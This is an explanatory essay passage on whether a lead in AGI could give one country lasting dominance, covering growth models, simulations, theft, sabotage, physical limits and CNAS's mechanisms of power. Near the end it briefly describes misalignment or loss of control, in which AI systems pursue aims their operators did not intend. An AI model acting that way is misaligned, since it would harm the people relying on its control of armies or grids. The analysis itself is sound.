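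The GitHub count has its own limits, because writing code is different from deciding which experiments are worth running. Claims of AI-led research would be more convincing if developers published how much time and computation comparable advances took with and without AI agents, and if outsiders could check the results.

Many leaders of frontier AI companies think scaling laws will continue to hold. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These leaders know their systems well, but they also need investors to pay for enormous data centres. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named excessive concentration of power in one person or company as a major risk.

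### Imitation against feedback

A lead lasts only if whatever makes it grow is stronger than the forces that spread knowledge. If G is the gap between leader and follower, a simple version of this idea is

G(t) = G₀ e^((a − b)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start, a is the yearly strength of the feedback that widens it, and b is the yearly rate at which imitation closes it. Suppose the gap starts at 10 per cent. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it grows to 74 per cent in ten years. If b rises to 0.6, it shrinks to less than 4 per cent. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on a and b and has nothing to do with its initial size.

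*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, imitation and the cost of building up capital made the economies converge, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

Sytsma found that self-improving AI was enough to produce dominance but not necessary. A leader could also widen its lead because wide use of its systems gave it data to improve them, or because it reinvested its profits in more hardware. The second route resembles the growth of network hubs. Sytsma also found that a follower could delay or avoid this gradual kind of dominance if it acted while the gap was small, but could do little once self-improvement was under way.

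These simulations show which assumptions lead to dominance but don't estimate how likely it is. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably. If a country's AI still needed many human supervisors or often failed, the country would probably gain less from its lead.

Theft could make imitation much faster. A rival that stole a model able to do AI research would gain the knowledge behind it and could also use the model to improve its own, though it would still need enough chips to run many copies. Better security and hiding models' reasoning would slow copying. A leader could also keep its best model for internal use, so that outsiders could not train their own models on its outputs. The present lag of a few months was measured on models that rivals could query, so the lag may be longer if leaders become more secretive.

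### Sabotage and physical limits

The more a rival believes that a lead in AI would be decisive, the more reason it has to interfere before the lead becomes permanent. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position in their scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing" to Japan's before it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, when American sanctions made Japan's leaders fear decline. In the scenario, China might threaten Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC. But China has less reason to fear conquest because it has nuclear weapons, and it has more to lose from war because, unlike Japan in 1941, it is deeply integrated into world trade.

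Sabotage could prevent a singleton just by delaying the leader. A cyber attack that delays the leader by four months would be enough to reverse a three-month lead. The leader could reduce this risk by spreading its work over many sites. A failed attack might also provoke a war, so sabotage makes a single centre less certain but doesn't make the world safer.

Physical work also limits how fast AI can improve itself. Let f be the share of research time that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for chips, training runs and experiments, and let s be how many times faster AI does the rest. The whole process speeds up by

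1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If AI can't speed up 30% of research time but makes the rest 10 times as fast, research overall goes about 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only about 3.3 times as fast. This limit would rise if AI found ways to learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments. New data centres take about two years to build, even in the United States, and their chips depend on factories in several other countries.

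Those countries would matter in the wider economy too. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme case in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world output. If it starts with about a quarter, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would have to rise 297-fold, from 1 to 3 to 99 to 1. That would take about 60 years if the ratio rose by 10 per cent a year, and about 14 years at 50 per cent. A better AI model would not be enough without an unprecedented industrial expansion.

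Forethought points out that most of the inputs that complement AI are outside the United States. Foreign factories, mines, hospitals and skilled workers would therefore produce much of the added value if their countries could still use frontier AI. The American government could keep more of the gains at home by denying access, but American companies would lose customers. This balance could change if robots and new factories let the United States replace foreign inputs altogether.

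### Turning AGI into power

CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To do so, the AI must perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and the attempt may sometimes fail. CNAS defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. This definition is looser than RAND's, so AGI in this sense is even less likely to lead automatically to dominance.

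CNAS identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. The most familiar is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. A country with AGI would still have to reorganise its businesses and train people to use it, as countries did with electric motors, so a rival that adopted slightly worse AI more quickly might gain as much.

A state whose companies supplied most of the world's AI assistants could also influence what people everywhere read and believe by shaping the assistants' answers, at least while users trusted them. If the manipulation became obvious, foreign governments would have a reason to switch to open models, just as surveillance gave some of them a reason to avoid American networks.

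New military capabilities could be more decisive, especially if they let an attacker disable a rival's defences before it could respond. But a country has to manufacture new weapons and its army has to learn to use them, as Russia and Ukraine have had to do with drones. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the United States might be unable to dictate to China even with far greater conventional strength.

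The remaining two mechanisms could weaken the country that gets AGI first. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their operators did not intend. The first country to give AGI control of its army or power grid would be the first to suffer if the AGI failed. The other is AGI's indirect political effects. In RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, high unemployment and disinformation leave the American government with fewer resources to act abroad, although a government under such pressure could also become more aggressive.

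CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It adds that these phases may blur if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. The leading country might then not realise that it had an opportunity to dominate, and its rival might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed the leader had that opportunity.
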